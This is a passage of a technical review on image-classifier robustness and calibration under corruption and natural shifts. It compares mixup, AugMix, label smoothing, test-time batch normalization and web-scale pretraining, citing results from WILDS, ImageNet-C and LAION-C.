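Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity could explain the conflict. If robustness transfers between distortions that affect a network in similar ways, it should transfer from artificial distortions to natural ones only when the two are similar. The two papers used different natural test sets and partly different corruptions, so the degree of similarity may differ too.

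The results fit this fairly well. Artificial blur resembles real blur, and training that helped with one helped with the other, whereas French architecture resembles none of AugMix's operations. Taori and colleagues' correlations on video also fit, since moving subjects and cameras blur the picture. On one of the two sets of video frames, effective robustness correlated with robustness to defocus blur (0.66) and motion blur (0.51), but not fog (−0.04). On ImageNetV2, the correlations for the two blurs were only 0.27 and 0.20.

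However, Mintun and colleagues did not study natural shifts, and their distance measure can't easily be applied to them. It compares a network's features for a picture before and after a transform, but a photograph of a storefront in Lyon has no matching original among photographs of Chicago. Comparing average features over the two sets of photographs would mix the change of style with differences in what the photographs show. Until someone solves this, it is easy to see whether the gain transferred and then call the natural shift similar or dissimilar to the augmentations accordingly.

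### Calibration on images from new hospitals, cameras and regions

The experiments in this section so far measured only accuracy. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, who found that mixup's advantage on corrupted CIFAR images disappeared after temperature scaling, also measured calibration on three natural shifts from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks for such shifts. In Camelyon17, a network looks for tumours in tissue samples from hospitals that didn't supply training data. In iWildCam, it identifies 182 animal species in pictures from cameras at new locations. In FMoW, it sorts satellite images from other years and regions into 62 types of land use.

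They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on each dataset. The results below are for the shifted test sets, averaged over three training runs.

| Test set | Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospitals** | Ordinary | 86.8% | 12.23% | 6.18% |
| | Label smoothing | 85.9% | 8.26% | 7.55% |
| | Mixup | 88.3% | 2.62% | 2.05% |
| | AugMix | 71.0% | 16.99% | 8.19% |
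| **Wildlife cameras** | Ordinary | 77.5% | 14.99% | 3.61% |
| | Label smoothing | 77.4% | 8.60% | 5.98% |
| | Mixup | 75.9% | 3.50% | 3.88% |
| | AugMix | 49.1% | 22.18% | 3.36% |
| **Satellite images** | Ordinary | 52.3% | 41.94% | 5.70% |
| | Label smoothing | 50.9% | 33.64% | 6.91% |
| | Mixup | 51.5% | 25.16% | 5.53% |
| | AugMix | 27.5% | 48.68% | 3.08% |

Without temperature scaling, mixup had a much lower ECE than ordinary training on all three, and AugMix had a higher one. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix usually ranks above mixup. Zhang, Xu and colleagues take this reversal as a sign that aggressive augmentation works on synthetic shifts and fails on real ones.

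### AugMix's loss of accuracy

AugMix's accuracy fell so far that we can't tell from its ECE whether the gains carry over. If the networks were overconfident throughout, their average confidence on satellite images was about 94% with ordinary training and 76% with AugMix. AugMix would then have lowered confidence by about 18 points, but it lowered accuracy by 25, so the gap between them grew by 7 points. The pattern is the same on the other two datasets.

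AugMix may have reduced accuracy because its operations remove information that these tasks need. Solarizing and posterizing, for example, change colours drastically, and colour matters in stained tissue. Or the training settings may have been wrong. The paper's appendix describes the AugMix setup only as the default parameters of the official code, which Hendrycks and colleagues wrote for CIFAR and ImageNet. The fine-tuning runs were short, with 10 passes through the wildlife images and 12 through the tissue samples, and the appendix doesn't mention adjusting AugMix for them.

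Wrong settings seem more likely to be the main cause. Accuracy on the wildlife pictures fell by 28 points with AugMix, although they are ordinary photographs of animals, much like many of those in ImageNet, where AugMix raises accuracy. In the same paper, AugMix also reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 14.5% on Tiny-ImageNet-C, which tests the corruptions AugMix was designed for, so natural shift can't explain that failure. On the storefronts, AugMix had a slightly lower error than ordinary training in every test condition.

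A simple, useful control would be to test AugMix on satellite images from the same years and regions as the training set. If it also loses 25 points on those images, the shift isn't responsible for the loss. Zhang, Xu and colleagues don't report AugMix's accuracy on unshifted images from these three datasets.

Temperature scaling changes the ranking again, giving AugMix the lowest ECE in the table on wildlife and satellite images. This isn't a success either, because a network that is right 27% of the time with about 27% confidence is well calibrated on average but still nearly useless for mapping land use.

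### The source of mixup's gain

Mixup's ECE was 10 to 17 points lower than ordinary training's, but its accuracy was only 1.5 points higher on the tissue samples and slightly lower on the other two datasets. Accuracy doesn't explain the lower ECE, so mixup's average confidence must have fallen. Label smoothing, which leaves the images unchanged, achieved 41% to 56% of mixup's reduction in ECE with labels softened by only 5%. Softer labels thus account for much of the gain, and perhaps nearly all of it, since stronger smoothing would have lowered confidence further.

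When both were temperature-scaled, networks trained with mixup and networks trained ordinarily had ECEs within 0.3 points of each other on wildlife and satellite images. On satellite images, an ordinary network with temperature scaling had an ECE of 5.7%, compared with 25.2% for a mixup network without it.

That comparison may make temperature scaling look better than it is. On CIFAR-10-C, scaling removed only about a quarter of the ordinary network's ECE, but here it removed 76% on wildlife images and 86% on satellite images. The reason may be the held-out images used to fit the temperature. In another experiment in the paper, networks were right on 60% to 64% of the wildlife validation images and 72% to 77% of the test images, which would be odd if the validation images came from familiar cameras. WILDS supplies a validation set from other locations. A temperature fitted on it would already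 allow for unfamiliar cameras, so an engineer with no images from new locations couldn't expect the same result.

The tissue samples are an exception. After scaling, mixup's ECE was 2.0%, compared with 6.2% for ordinary training, and its higher accuracy can explain at most 1.5 points of that difference. Here the paper treats the validation set as unshifted, so the temperature probably had no such advantage. This is some evidence that mixup can do more than lower confidence when the shift is natural, although it comes from one two-class task. Calibration on this dataset also varies between experiments. The method proposed by Zhang, Xu and colleagues has an ECE of 2.4% in one and 1.1% in another.

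Their proposed method includes an augmentation. In each pass, it picks 5% of the training images, divides them into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and removes fine detail by coarsely rounding each block's frequency components. This is the lossy step of JPEG compression, one of the 15 test corruptions, so the method's scores on CIFAR-10-C are open to the overlap objection. That objection doesn't apply to the natural shifts. On wildlife images, Zhang, Xu and colleagues report an ECE of 2.6% with this filter and 7.0% for the same type of loss without it, at almost the same accuracy (73.3% and 73.5%). On tissue samples, the difference was only half a point. The loss has a strength setting that may have differed between the two cases, so the filter may not account for the whole improvement. Still, an augmentation that overlaps with a benchmark can apparently also improve calibration outside it.

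### Lower confidence without augmentation

If mixup helps on natural shifts mainly by lowering confidence, methods that only lower confidence should help too. Roschewitz and colleagues provide a much broader test of this, with 420 networks and eight tasks. The shifts include mammograms from other scanners, chest X-rays from another hospital, retina photographs from other countries, differently stained tissue, new wildlife cameras, and drawings in place of photographs. In the remaining two tasks, broad categories of objects contain different subtypes in training and testing. The study compared losses and recalibration methods but not augmentations, so it can't show whether AugMix or mixup's blended images help.

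The most successful training method combined label smoothing with entropy regularization, which rewards the network for spreading its probability over several classes. With $C$ classes, the loss for one image is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{C} \tilde y_k \ln p_k \;-\; \alpha H(p), \qquad \tilde y_k = (1-\lambda)\,y_k + \frac{\lambda}{C}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{C} p_k \ln p_k$$

Roschewitz and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.05 and $\alpha$ to 0.1 for every task. They did not tune either on shifted images, because in practice nobody has those in advance.

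Among networks trained from scratch and not recalibrated afterwards, the combination had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On the two tasks with new subtypes, its ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither part alone was as consistent. Accuracy was similar across the losses, so the gain came from the networks' confidences. The combination also did best on six of the eight tasks when the networks started from pretrained foundation models.

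Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on unshifted images. Across all the methods in the study, lower ECE under shift went with higher ECE on unshifted data in five of the eight tasks. Mixup shows the same trade-off between corrupted and clean CIFAR-10 images, probably because of the same general drop in confidence.

Once networks were recalibrated after training, no special loss consistently beat the ordinary one. The best results for single networks came from a small change to temperature scaling. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, such as fabric or bark, to the held-out images, about one for every ten. They labeled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class, so the fitted temperature had to lower the network's confidence on the textures. This improved calibration under shift, even for medical scans, which look nothing like the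 textures, but it sometimes made calibration on unshifted images considerably worse.

With ensembles, adding the textures often worsened calibration on both shifted and familiar images, probably because underconfidence accumulated, as Wen and colleagues found in ensembles trained with mixup. Applying ordinary temperature scaling to each network before averaging worked better.

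## Does test-time batch normalization depend on how corruption benchmarks are built?

The benefit of test-time batch normalization depends largely on how corruption benchmarks are built. The method normalizes a network's internal activations with statistics from the current test batch instead of those stored in training. On CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, it roughly halves the calibration error of an ordinary network without retraining. But researchers usually run these benchmarks in large batches in which every image has the same corruption at the same severity and the classes are well mixed. When each batch contained many corruptions, the accuracy gain on ImageNet-C almost vanished. When images came in class order, the method often did far worse than the unmodified network.

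### How the method works

A convolutional network has many channels, each of which responds to a certain pattern at every position in the image. A batch normalization layer keeps the activations of each channel $c$ in a stable range by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu_c}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \epsilon}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the layer then rescales the result with two learned numbers. During training, the layer computes $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ over all positions in all images of the current batch. Afterwards, engineers normally freeze both at their long-run averages so that the prediction for one image doesn't depend on the others. Test-time batch normalization instead keeps computing them from each batch, which requires no labels and leaves the weights unchanged.

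Suppose a channel responds to stripes, and a batch contains two horses with an activation of 8 and two zebras with an activation of 12. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, so the layer outputs −1 for horses and 1 for zebras. Now suppose a corruption halves every activation and adds 12, which gives 16 for horses and 18 for zebras. The stored statistics turn these into 3 and 4, far outside the usual range. The batch's own mean is 17 and its standard deviation is 1, so renormalizing gives −1 and 1 again. The same happens for any corruption that turns every activation $x$ into $ax + b$ with a positive $a$:

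$$\frac{(ax+b) - (a\mu+b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, describe this as the method's best case. This best case requires $a$ and $b$ to be the same for every image and position, which is only approximately true of real corruptions.

Nado and colleagues think test-time batch normalization improves calibration because corrupted images push activations outside the range seen in training, where a network can be wrong and still confident. They also compare the denominator in the normalization formula to a temperature that adjusts to each batch.

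### Results on the standard benchmarks

With test-time batch normalization, Nado and colleagues reached an mCE of 60.28% on ImageNet-C, the best result they knew of without extra augmentation or changes to training. Calibration also improved on both ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. When they combined the method with an ensemble of ten networks, the Brier score on CIFAR-10-C hardly got worse as corruption became more severe. On ImageNet-C, this combination had the best accuracy and Brier score, but a worse ECE than the ensemble with stored statistics. Nado and colleagues attribute this to the way ECE groups predictions. Underconfidence may also have accumulated in the ensemble, as it does in ensembles trained with mixup.

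In the concurrent paper *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) lowered the mCE of a 50-layer network from 76.7% to 62.2% by computing batch normalization statistics from all 50,000 images with the same corruption and severity. The method improved all 25 pretrained networks in a standard library, often by around 10 points.

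Burns and Steinhardt give accuracy and ECE for the same networks. Besides corrupted images, they tested ImageNetV2 and the repainted pictures of Stylized ImageNet.

| Test set | Accuracy, stored statistics | Accuracy, test statistics | ECE, stored statistics | ECE, test statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3% | 83.6% | 21.5% | 11.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet-C | 24.7% | 40.1% | 25.0% | 15.2% |
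| ImageNet-C | 38.1% | 46.9% | 12.0% | 5.2% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1% | 10.2% | 30.9% | 12.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.2% | 60.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% |

On all three corruption benchmarks, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell, so higher accuracy could explain the whole calibration gain, as it could for AugMix. On Stylized ImageNet, ECE fell by 18 points and accuracy rose by only 3, so most of that drop in ECE must come from lower confidence.

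The method slightly reduced accuracy on clean images, from 94.8% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10. Burns and Steinhardt traced this drop to the random crops used in training, which leave black edges on many images and so affect the stored statistics. Test images don't have these edges, so renormalizing adjusts for a harmless difference. When they computed the test statistics on randomly cropped copies of the test images, accuracy returned to 94.8%.

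### The number of images

Statistics from a few images are noisy. Nado and colleagues found that 100 images per batch were enough for most of the benefit on CIFAR-10-C, and that larger batches added little. Schneider and colleagues needed about 8 images to beat the stored statistics on ImageNet-C and 16 to 32 to get close to the full gain. For smaller batches, they blend the two sets of statistics. With $n$ test images, the mean becomes

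$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{train}} + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_{\text{test}}$$

and the variance follows the same rule. $N$ sets how much the stored statistics count. With $N = 16$, a single test image gets a weight of 1/17. Even one image reduced the mCE from 76.7% to 71.4%, because an image contributes many positions to each channel's average. About a third of the full gain therefore doesn't depend on large batches, or on what the other images in the batch look like.

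Nado and colleagues also computed the statistics once, from the first batch of each corruption and severity, and reused them for all later batches. Performance dropped only marginally. The network therefore needs statistics that suit the corruption, not the exact batch. An engineer could fix the statistics after one batch so that later predictions no longer depend on the other images in the batch. But this works only while the corruption stays the same, as it does within each part of the benchmark.

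### Several corruptions in one batch

If the batch contains a clean horse and zebra (8 and 12) and a corrupted horse and zebra (16 and 18), its mean is 13.5 and its standard deviation is about 3.8. The four outputs are −1.4, −0.4, 0.7 and 1.2. The corrupted horse (0.7) appears more striped than the clean zebra (−0.4) because a single mean and standard deviation cannot undo two different corruptions.

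Schneider and colleagues tested this by shuffling all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together. Test-time statistics then reduced the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. When they tested one corruption and severity at a time, the same type of network improved by 11.5 points.

Nado and colleagues report a more favourable result from mixing 5 or 19 types of shift in batches of 500. Test-time statistics still gave better calibration than stored ones on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, though the mixing reduced the benefit. The two findings may be compatible, because Schneider and colleagues measured only errors. In the example, renormalizing fails to separate horses from zebras, but it brings the activations back into their usual range. That could make a network less overconfident without making it more accurate.

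Mixing corruptions also changes which kind of network looks most robust. Schneider and colleagues trained 50-layer networks without batch normalization, using either group normalization, which normalizes each image separately, or an initialization method called Fixup. With one corruption at a time, these networks had an mCE of about 72%, 10 points worse than the renormalized network. On the shuffled images, their errors were 57.3% and 56.8%, about 4 points better than the renormalized network's.

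A corruption can also differ between parts of the same image. Burns and Steinhardt put a black border around test images that left a quarter of the area visible. Normalizing with test-time statistics reduced accuracy from 65.0% to 52.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.6% to 11.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. The black pixels dominate each channel's average, so the layer rescales the centre, which needed no correction. The corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C mostly affect the whole image, so they seldom expose this weakness.

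### ShiftMatch

ShiftMatch, the method of Wang and Aitchison, extends the idea from means and variances to spatial patterns. Blur, for example, makes neighbouring pixels more alike, which a channel's mean and variance describe poorly. For each channel, ShiftMatch measures how activations at different positions vary together, and transforms the test activations until this covariance matches the one from training:

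$$H_{\text{new}} = \tilde H_{\text{test}}\,\Sigma_{\text{test}}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{\text{train}}^{1/2} + M_{\text{train}}$$

$\tilde H_{\text{test}}$ contains the test activations minus their mean, the two $\Sigma$ are the covariance matrices, and $M_{\text{train}}$ is the training mean. Wang and Aitchison show that with unlimited images this transformation removes Gaussian blur exactly, because the blur is the same in every part of every image.

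At the highest severity on CIFAR-10-C, ShiftMatch was 4.9 points more accurate than matching only means and variances for a single network, and 1.8 points more accurate for an ensemble. Wang and Aitchison say ShiftMatch's key limitation is that it relies on a batch of similarly corrupted images. When batches were half clean and half corrupted, both methods still helped, but less than when every image was corrupted.

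### The mix and order of classes

The method also assumes that the test batch has roughly the same mix of classes as the training set. If all four animals in the example are zebras, every activation is 12 and so is the mean. The layer then outputs 0 for all of them, so the stripes no longer help the network identify them.

A less extreme imbalance is harmful too. Burns and Steinhardt consider a single normally distributed feature with a variance of 1 and a mean of −2 for one class and 2 for the other. A classifier that separates the classes at zero makes about 2% errors. If seven-eighths of the test cases come from the first class, the overall mean falls to −1.5. Moving it back to zero shifts the first class's mean to −0.5, and the error rises to about 27%.

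They saw the same problem on CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy with test-time statistics fell as they limited the test images to fewer classes, and was below 50% with one class. Accuracy stayed high when the last 16 of the network's 37 normalization layers kept their stored statistics. Early layers mostly detect edges and colours, which all classes share, while later layers respond to features of particular classes.

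In *NOTE*, Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022) changed only the order of the images. They tested an 18-layer network at the highest severity, one corruption at a time, in batches of 64. In the ordered version of the two CIFAR sets, images of the same class tended to arrive together. For ImageNet-C, they sorted the images by class. The table gives error rates.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, ordered | CIFAR-100-C, shuffled | CIFAR-100-C, ordered | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, ordered |
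|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3% | 42.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Test-time batch normalization | 21.6% | 73.4% | 46.6% | 65.0% | 76.0% | 96.9% |
| LAME | 44.1% | 36.2% | 68.8% | 63.3% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| NOTE | 20.1% | 21.1% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 70.3% | 80.6% |

On CIFAR-10-C, test-time batch normalization halved the error when the classes were shuffled and raised it by 31 points when they were not. The corruption was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the order alone. Larger batches reduced the harm because they contain more classes.

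LAME leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its predictions so that similar images in a batch tend to get the same label. This helps when a batch contains few classes and slightly hurts when it contains many, the opposite of test-time batch normalization. NOTE, Gong and colleagues' method, does well with both kinds of batch. It keeps the stored statistics for an image unless the image's own statistics differ from them by more than chance would explain. It also updates the stored values from a memory of 64 images, sampled evenly over everything seen so far and balanced across the predicted classes. But it requires a modified normalization layer during training, so it can't simply be switched on in an existing network.

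*Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAME and compared it with other methods under seven conditions. Four used shuffled images, two of them with very unequal class sizes, and three used ordered images, including frames from two video collections. Averaged over these conditions and three 50-layer networks, accuracy was 51.0% without adaptation, 46.9% with test-time batch normalization and 55.0% with LAME. The ranking depends on which conditions are averaged, and five of these seven had very unequal class sizes or ordered images.

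More recent work confirms that batch composition matters. *Distribution Alignment for Fully Test-Time Adaptation with Dynamic Online Data Streams* (2024) also finds that test-time normalization gets worse on ordered images. *UniTTA* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 36 scenarios that vary the order and balance of corruptions and classes independently. *BoTTA* (2025) still criticizes most benchmarks for neglecting multiple corruptions and limited sets of classes. It also cites TTAB, an earlier comparison of ten adaptation methods, which found that they were sensitive to their settings, depended on the model and had limited robustness. *Tempora* (2026), which studies how adaptation methods perform under time pressure, still uses the favourable arrangement, testing one ImageNet-C corruption at a time in random batches of 64 and resetting each method between corruptions.

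Some newer methods avoid batch statistics. Before any test image arrives, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, use the trained classifier to work out where the features of each class should lie. They then adjust the network to move test features towards those points. On ImageNet-C, with one image at a time in random order, their method reached 49.6% accuracy with a 50-layer network. Tent, an older method that trains the normalization layers to make predictions more certain, reached 24.1%. A network that learns from its own predictions can also end up assigning nearly everything to a few classes. In tests on fog, recent methods collapsed in this way in up to two-thirds of 100 runs, but the method of Hwang and colleagues never did. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) warns of a similar collapse in adapted vision-language models when class proportions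 shift severely.

The main results of Gong, Boudiaf, Hwang and their colleagues are all accuracies or error rates, so they don't show how calibration changes when classes arrive in order. Calibration probably gets worse too. With test-time batch normalization, a network classified only 27% of ordered CIFAR-10-C images correctly, so its average confidence would have to fall to about 27% for it to stay calibrated.

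### Natural shifts and pretraining

Photographs from a new source rarely share one simple distortion, so there is less for renormalization to undo. On ImageNetV2, Nado and colleagues found that renormalization lowered a 50-layer network's accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3% but improved its ECE from 8.5% to 6.5%. The Brier score got worse, from 0.514 to 0.547 on a scale from 0 to 2, so the predictions were less useful overall despite the better ECE. For an ensemble, both accuracy and ECE got worse. On ImageNet-A, another network's ECE fell from 40.7% to 29.0% while its accuracy stayed below 2%, which again suggests that its confidence dropped.

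Test-time batch normalization does better on natural test sets with a change of style. Schneider and colleagues reduced the error on the renditions in ImageNet-R from 63.8% to 59.9%. On ObjectNet the error fell from 78.2% to 76.0%, but networks without batch normalization had an error about 5 points lower still. Burns and Steinhardt suggest that the method works like style transfer, because the channel statistics it matches mostly describe texture and style, not shape.

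Pretraining on very large datasets can also remove the benefit. Nado and colleagues report that test-time statistics worsened both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet-C for a network trained on 300 million extra images. They suspect that such a large dataset already contains many images resembling the corruptions, which makes the statistics stored from training better than those of a small test batch. Schneider and colleagues found that test-time statistics lowered the mCE of a 101-layer network by 9.9 points when it had trained only on ImageNet, but by just 0.1 points when it had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

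### The difference from augmentation overlap

Augmentation has to prepare a network for the test corruptions in advance, whereas test-time batch normalization computes its statistics from the corrupted test images themselves, without their labels. The two therefore need different controls. Testing on dissimilar corruptions, such as those in ImageNet-C-bar, shows how much an augmentation depends on overlap. It wouldn't show much about test-time normalization, because C-bar also applies its corruptions one at a time, so the network could compute new statistics for each. Shuffling the corruptions together and sorting the images by class shows that test-time normalization depends on the makeup of each batch. These changes have no effect on an AugMix network with stored statistics, because it classifies every image on its own.

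The two kinds of gain can still overlap, since Mintun and colleagues found that MSD predicts error even when only the normalization statistics change. If an augmentation helped only by supplying better statistics, its advantage over ordinary training should disappear once both networks use test-time statistics. The mCE figures that Schneider and colleagues report for 50-layer networks allow this comparison.

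| Training | mCE, stored statistics | Advantage over ordinary | mCE, test statistics | Advantage over ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | | 62.2% | |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 69.3% | 7.4 | 59.5% | 2.7 |
| Generated noise | 63.4% | 13.3 | 53.6% | 8.6 |
| AugMix | 65.3% | 11.4 | 51.0% | 11.2 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4% | 16.3 | 49.4% | 12.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 53.6% | 23.1 | 45.4% | 16.8 |

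AugMix kept almost all of its advantage, so better normalization statistics explain little of its gain on ImageNet-C. Stylized-ImageNet lost nearly two-thirds of its advantage, which fits the view that renormalizing corrects changes in style. Some shrinkage is expected anyway, because the renormalized networks make fewer mistakes for augmentation to correct.

### Homogeneous batches in real use

Testing a network on a batch of similar images doesn't necessarily give it an unfair advantage. ImageNet-C customarily gives a network one image at a time, which Schneider and colleagues argue underestimates robustness in many applications. A hospital's scanner affects all its images in much the same way, dirt stays on a factory camera until someone cleans it, and a car in a sandstorm films the same sandstorm for many minutes. Schneider and colleagues propose reporting separate scores with and without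 adaptation, so that readers can choose the one that matches their situation. Nado and colleagues add that large services already process images in batches of hundreds or thousands for efficiency, and that copies of a model in different places may each receive images affected by different local conditions.

These examples show that the corruption is often constant, but test-time batch normalization also needs the classes to be well mixed, and in the driving example they are not. Gong and colleagues adapted a network from ordinary street scenes to scenes with simulated rain, using consecutive frames from a driving dataset. The rain was consistent, but motorway footage shows mostly cars for long stretches. Test-time batch normalization raised the error from 12.3% to 35.4%.

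The scanner is a better case if the batch has about the same proportion of diseased patients as the training data. A hospital could collect such a batch when it installs the machine, compute the statistics once and keep them. The hospital would still need some labeled scans to check the result because, as Burns and Steinhardt point out, it may be hard to tell in practice whether the method's assumptions hold.

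## Does the overlap objection apply to models pretrained on web-scale data?

The objection still applies to these models, but the overlap comes from the pretraining images instead of a chosen augmentation. Web-scale collections contain hundreds of millions of images or more, and many are blurry, noisy or heavily compressed. A model can therefore have trained on corruptions like those in ImageNet-C even if nobody distorted its training images on purpose. One experiment traced more than half of a model's accuracy on drawings and paintings to similar images in its training data. The evidence on corruptions is less direct, and there is very little evidence on calibration.

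### Corruptions in web images

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. They argue that a model trained on such data has probably seen every realistic corruption, so a high score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that it can handle corruptions it hasn't seen. Nado and colleagues had already suspected this of a network pretrained on 300 million images.

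Overlap between web-scale pretraining data and the test corruptions is harder to control. Researchers can compare each of AugMix's nine operations with the test corruptions and leave out any that overlap, but a web collection has no list of the corruptions it contains. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the test corruptions, but a team that downloads 400 million pictures can't easily comply. The minimal sample distance doesn't help either, because a blurry web photograph has no sharp original to compare it with.

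### Filtering the pretraining data

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of familiarity by removing familiar images from CLIP's training data and training the model again. CLIP learns to match images with captions and classifies a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best. It does much better on sketches than networks trained on ImageNet. About 3.1% of the test sketches had near duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches that had nothing similar in LAION-400M, and up to 69% of those that had a duplicate there.

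They then removed every web image $x$ that was more similar to some test picture $t$ than any ImageNet training image was:

$$s(t, x) > \max_{x' \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t, x')$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity between two images' features in a CLIP network. CLIP was only slightly less accurate when retrained on the remaining images. The researchers concluded that close matches between training and test images can't fully explain its performance.

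But this filter removes only close matches to particular test pictures and leaves other drawings in the same style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the filtered collection still consisted of renditions, such as drawings and paintings, compared with at least 7.9% before filtering. They labeled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and built a collection of 57 million images that are almost all photographs. They trained CLIP from scratch on this collection and on others of the same size, and also removed misplaced images from the test sets.

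| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by 22 points, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so the loss probably persists in larger ones.

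The experiment doesn't show how much CLIP's performance depends on having seen blur or noise in training, because the photographs-only collection could still contain blurry and noisy photographs. An equivalent test for ImageNet-C would need a web-scale collection without corrupted images, which would be hard to build, partly because so many web images are compressed JPEGs.

### The construction of LAION-C

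Li and colleagues took the opposite approach and changed the test. They designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with a different photograph of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the picture sideways and separates the colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with overlapping squares, circles and stars.
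- **Stickers** covers it with small patches from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.

Each distortion has five intensities. Li and colleagues set the highest one so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would do no better than chance. They applied the distortions to 273 ImageNet validation images from each of 16 broad classes, such as dogs, boats and chairs, which gave about 131,000 test images.

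To check that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C, the LAION-C paper used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the mean and covariance of the features in two sets of images. The distance from LAION-400M was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. However, this measure can hide rare examples, a weakness that Mintun and colleagues found in averages. If 1% of LAION-400M looked like LAION-C's glitched pictures, the mean would barely move, but a model would still have trained on 4 million of them.

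Li and colleagues also treat LAION-C's greater difficulty as evidence that it is less familiar. This argument is weak because they chose distortions that were hard for models. At the highest intensity, the stickers hide about 92% of the object, so it would be hard to recognize even for a model that had seen many such pictures. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem in C-bar by matching its difficulty to that of ImageNet-C for an ordinary network.

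### Results on LAION-C

Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, two general-purpose models from 2024 (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The table shows accuracy for some of them. The ImageNet column uses all 1,000 classes, so it measures the models' general accuracy and isn't directly comparable with the other columns.

| Model or observer | Pretraining images | ImageNet | LAION-C | Shapes | Stickers |
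|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | None beyond ImageNet | 81.2% | 19.9% | 21.2% | 7.0% |
| ViT-B, 32-pixel patches | LAION-2B | 85.4% | 36.4% | 37.6% | 19.2% |
| ViT-B, 16-pixel patches | ImageNet-21k | 85.5% | 47.1% | 42.4% | 17.6% |
| BEiT-v2, large | ImageNet | 87.4% | 47.7% | 11.8% | 43.8% |
| ViT-H | LAION-2B | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.4% | 24.6% |
| EVA, giant | 30 million merged images | 89.8% | 67.5% | 81.0% | 53.4% |
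| GPT-4o | Not public | not tested | 54.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% |
| Best person | | | 55.2% | 40.4% | 35.7% |

The models' average accuracy stayed near or above 60% on ImageNet-C even as the corruptions got worse, but it was much lower on LAION-C and fell more steeply. Familiarity with LAION-C's distortions can make a large difference. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-H on training images with the same six distortions, its average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%.

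But the results don't show that high scores on ImageNet-C come only from familiarity. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the two benchmarks had a rank correlation of 0.66 (Kendall's τ), so about five out of six pairs of models kept their order. If web pretraining had helped only with known corruptions, the ranking should have changed more. The best models also beat the best person tested. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become substantially better at handling unexpected images, but suspect that some of this success comes from background cues that people don't use.

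Pretraining on web data did not guarantee a good result, however. The two ViT-B models were equally accurate on clean ImageNet, but the one pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion images, scored 11 points lower on LAION-C. That model's larger patches may be part of the reason.

LAION-C can also overlap with a training method. EVA and BEiT-v2 learned by filling in hidden parts of images, and Li and colleagues suggest this may help them recognize covered objects. Both models did well on stickers, but BEiT-v2 was close to chance on geometric shapes, so the training method can't fully explain the results. Li and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration.

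### Five models on C-bar

An earlier comparison by Mintun and colleagues seems to count against the objection. They used both ImageNet-C and C-bar to test five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation.

| Model | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on C-bar | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt, 101 layers, weakly supervised | 38.1% | 39.2% | +1.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55.7% | 53.4% | −2.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with Noisy Student | 52.1% | 52.2% | +0.1 |
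| Small vision transformer | 44.5% | 41.1% | −3.4 |
| ResNeSt, 50 layers | 44.4% | 41.6% | −2.8 |

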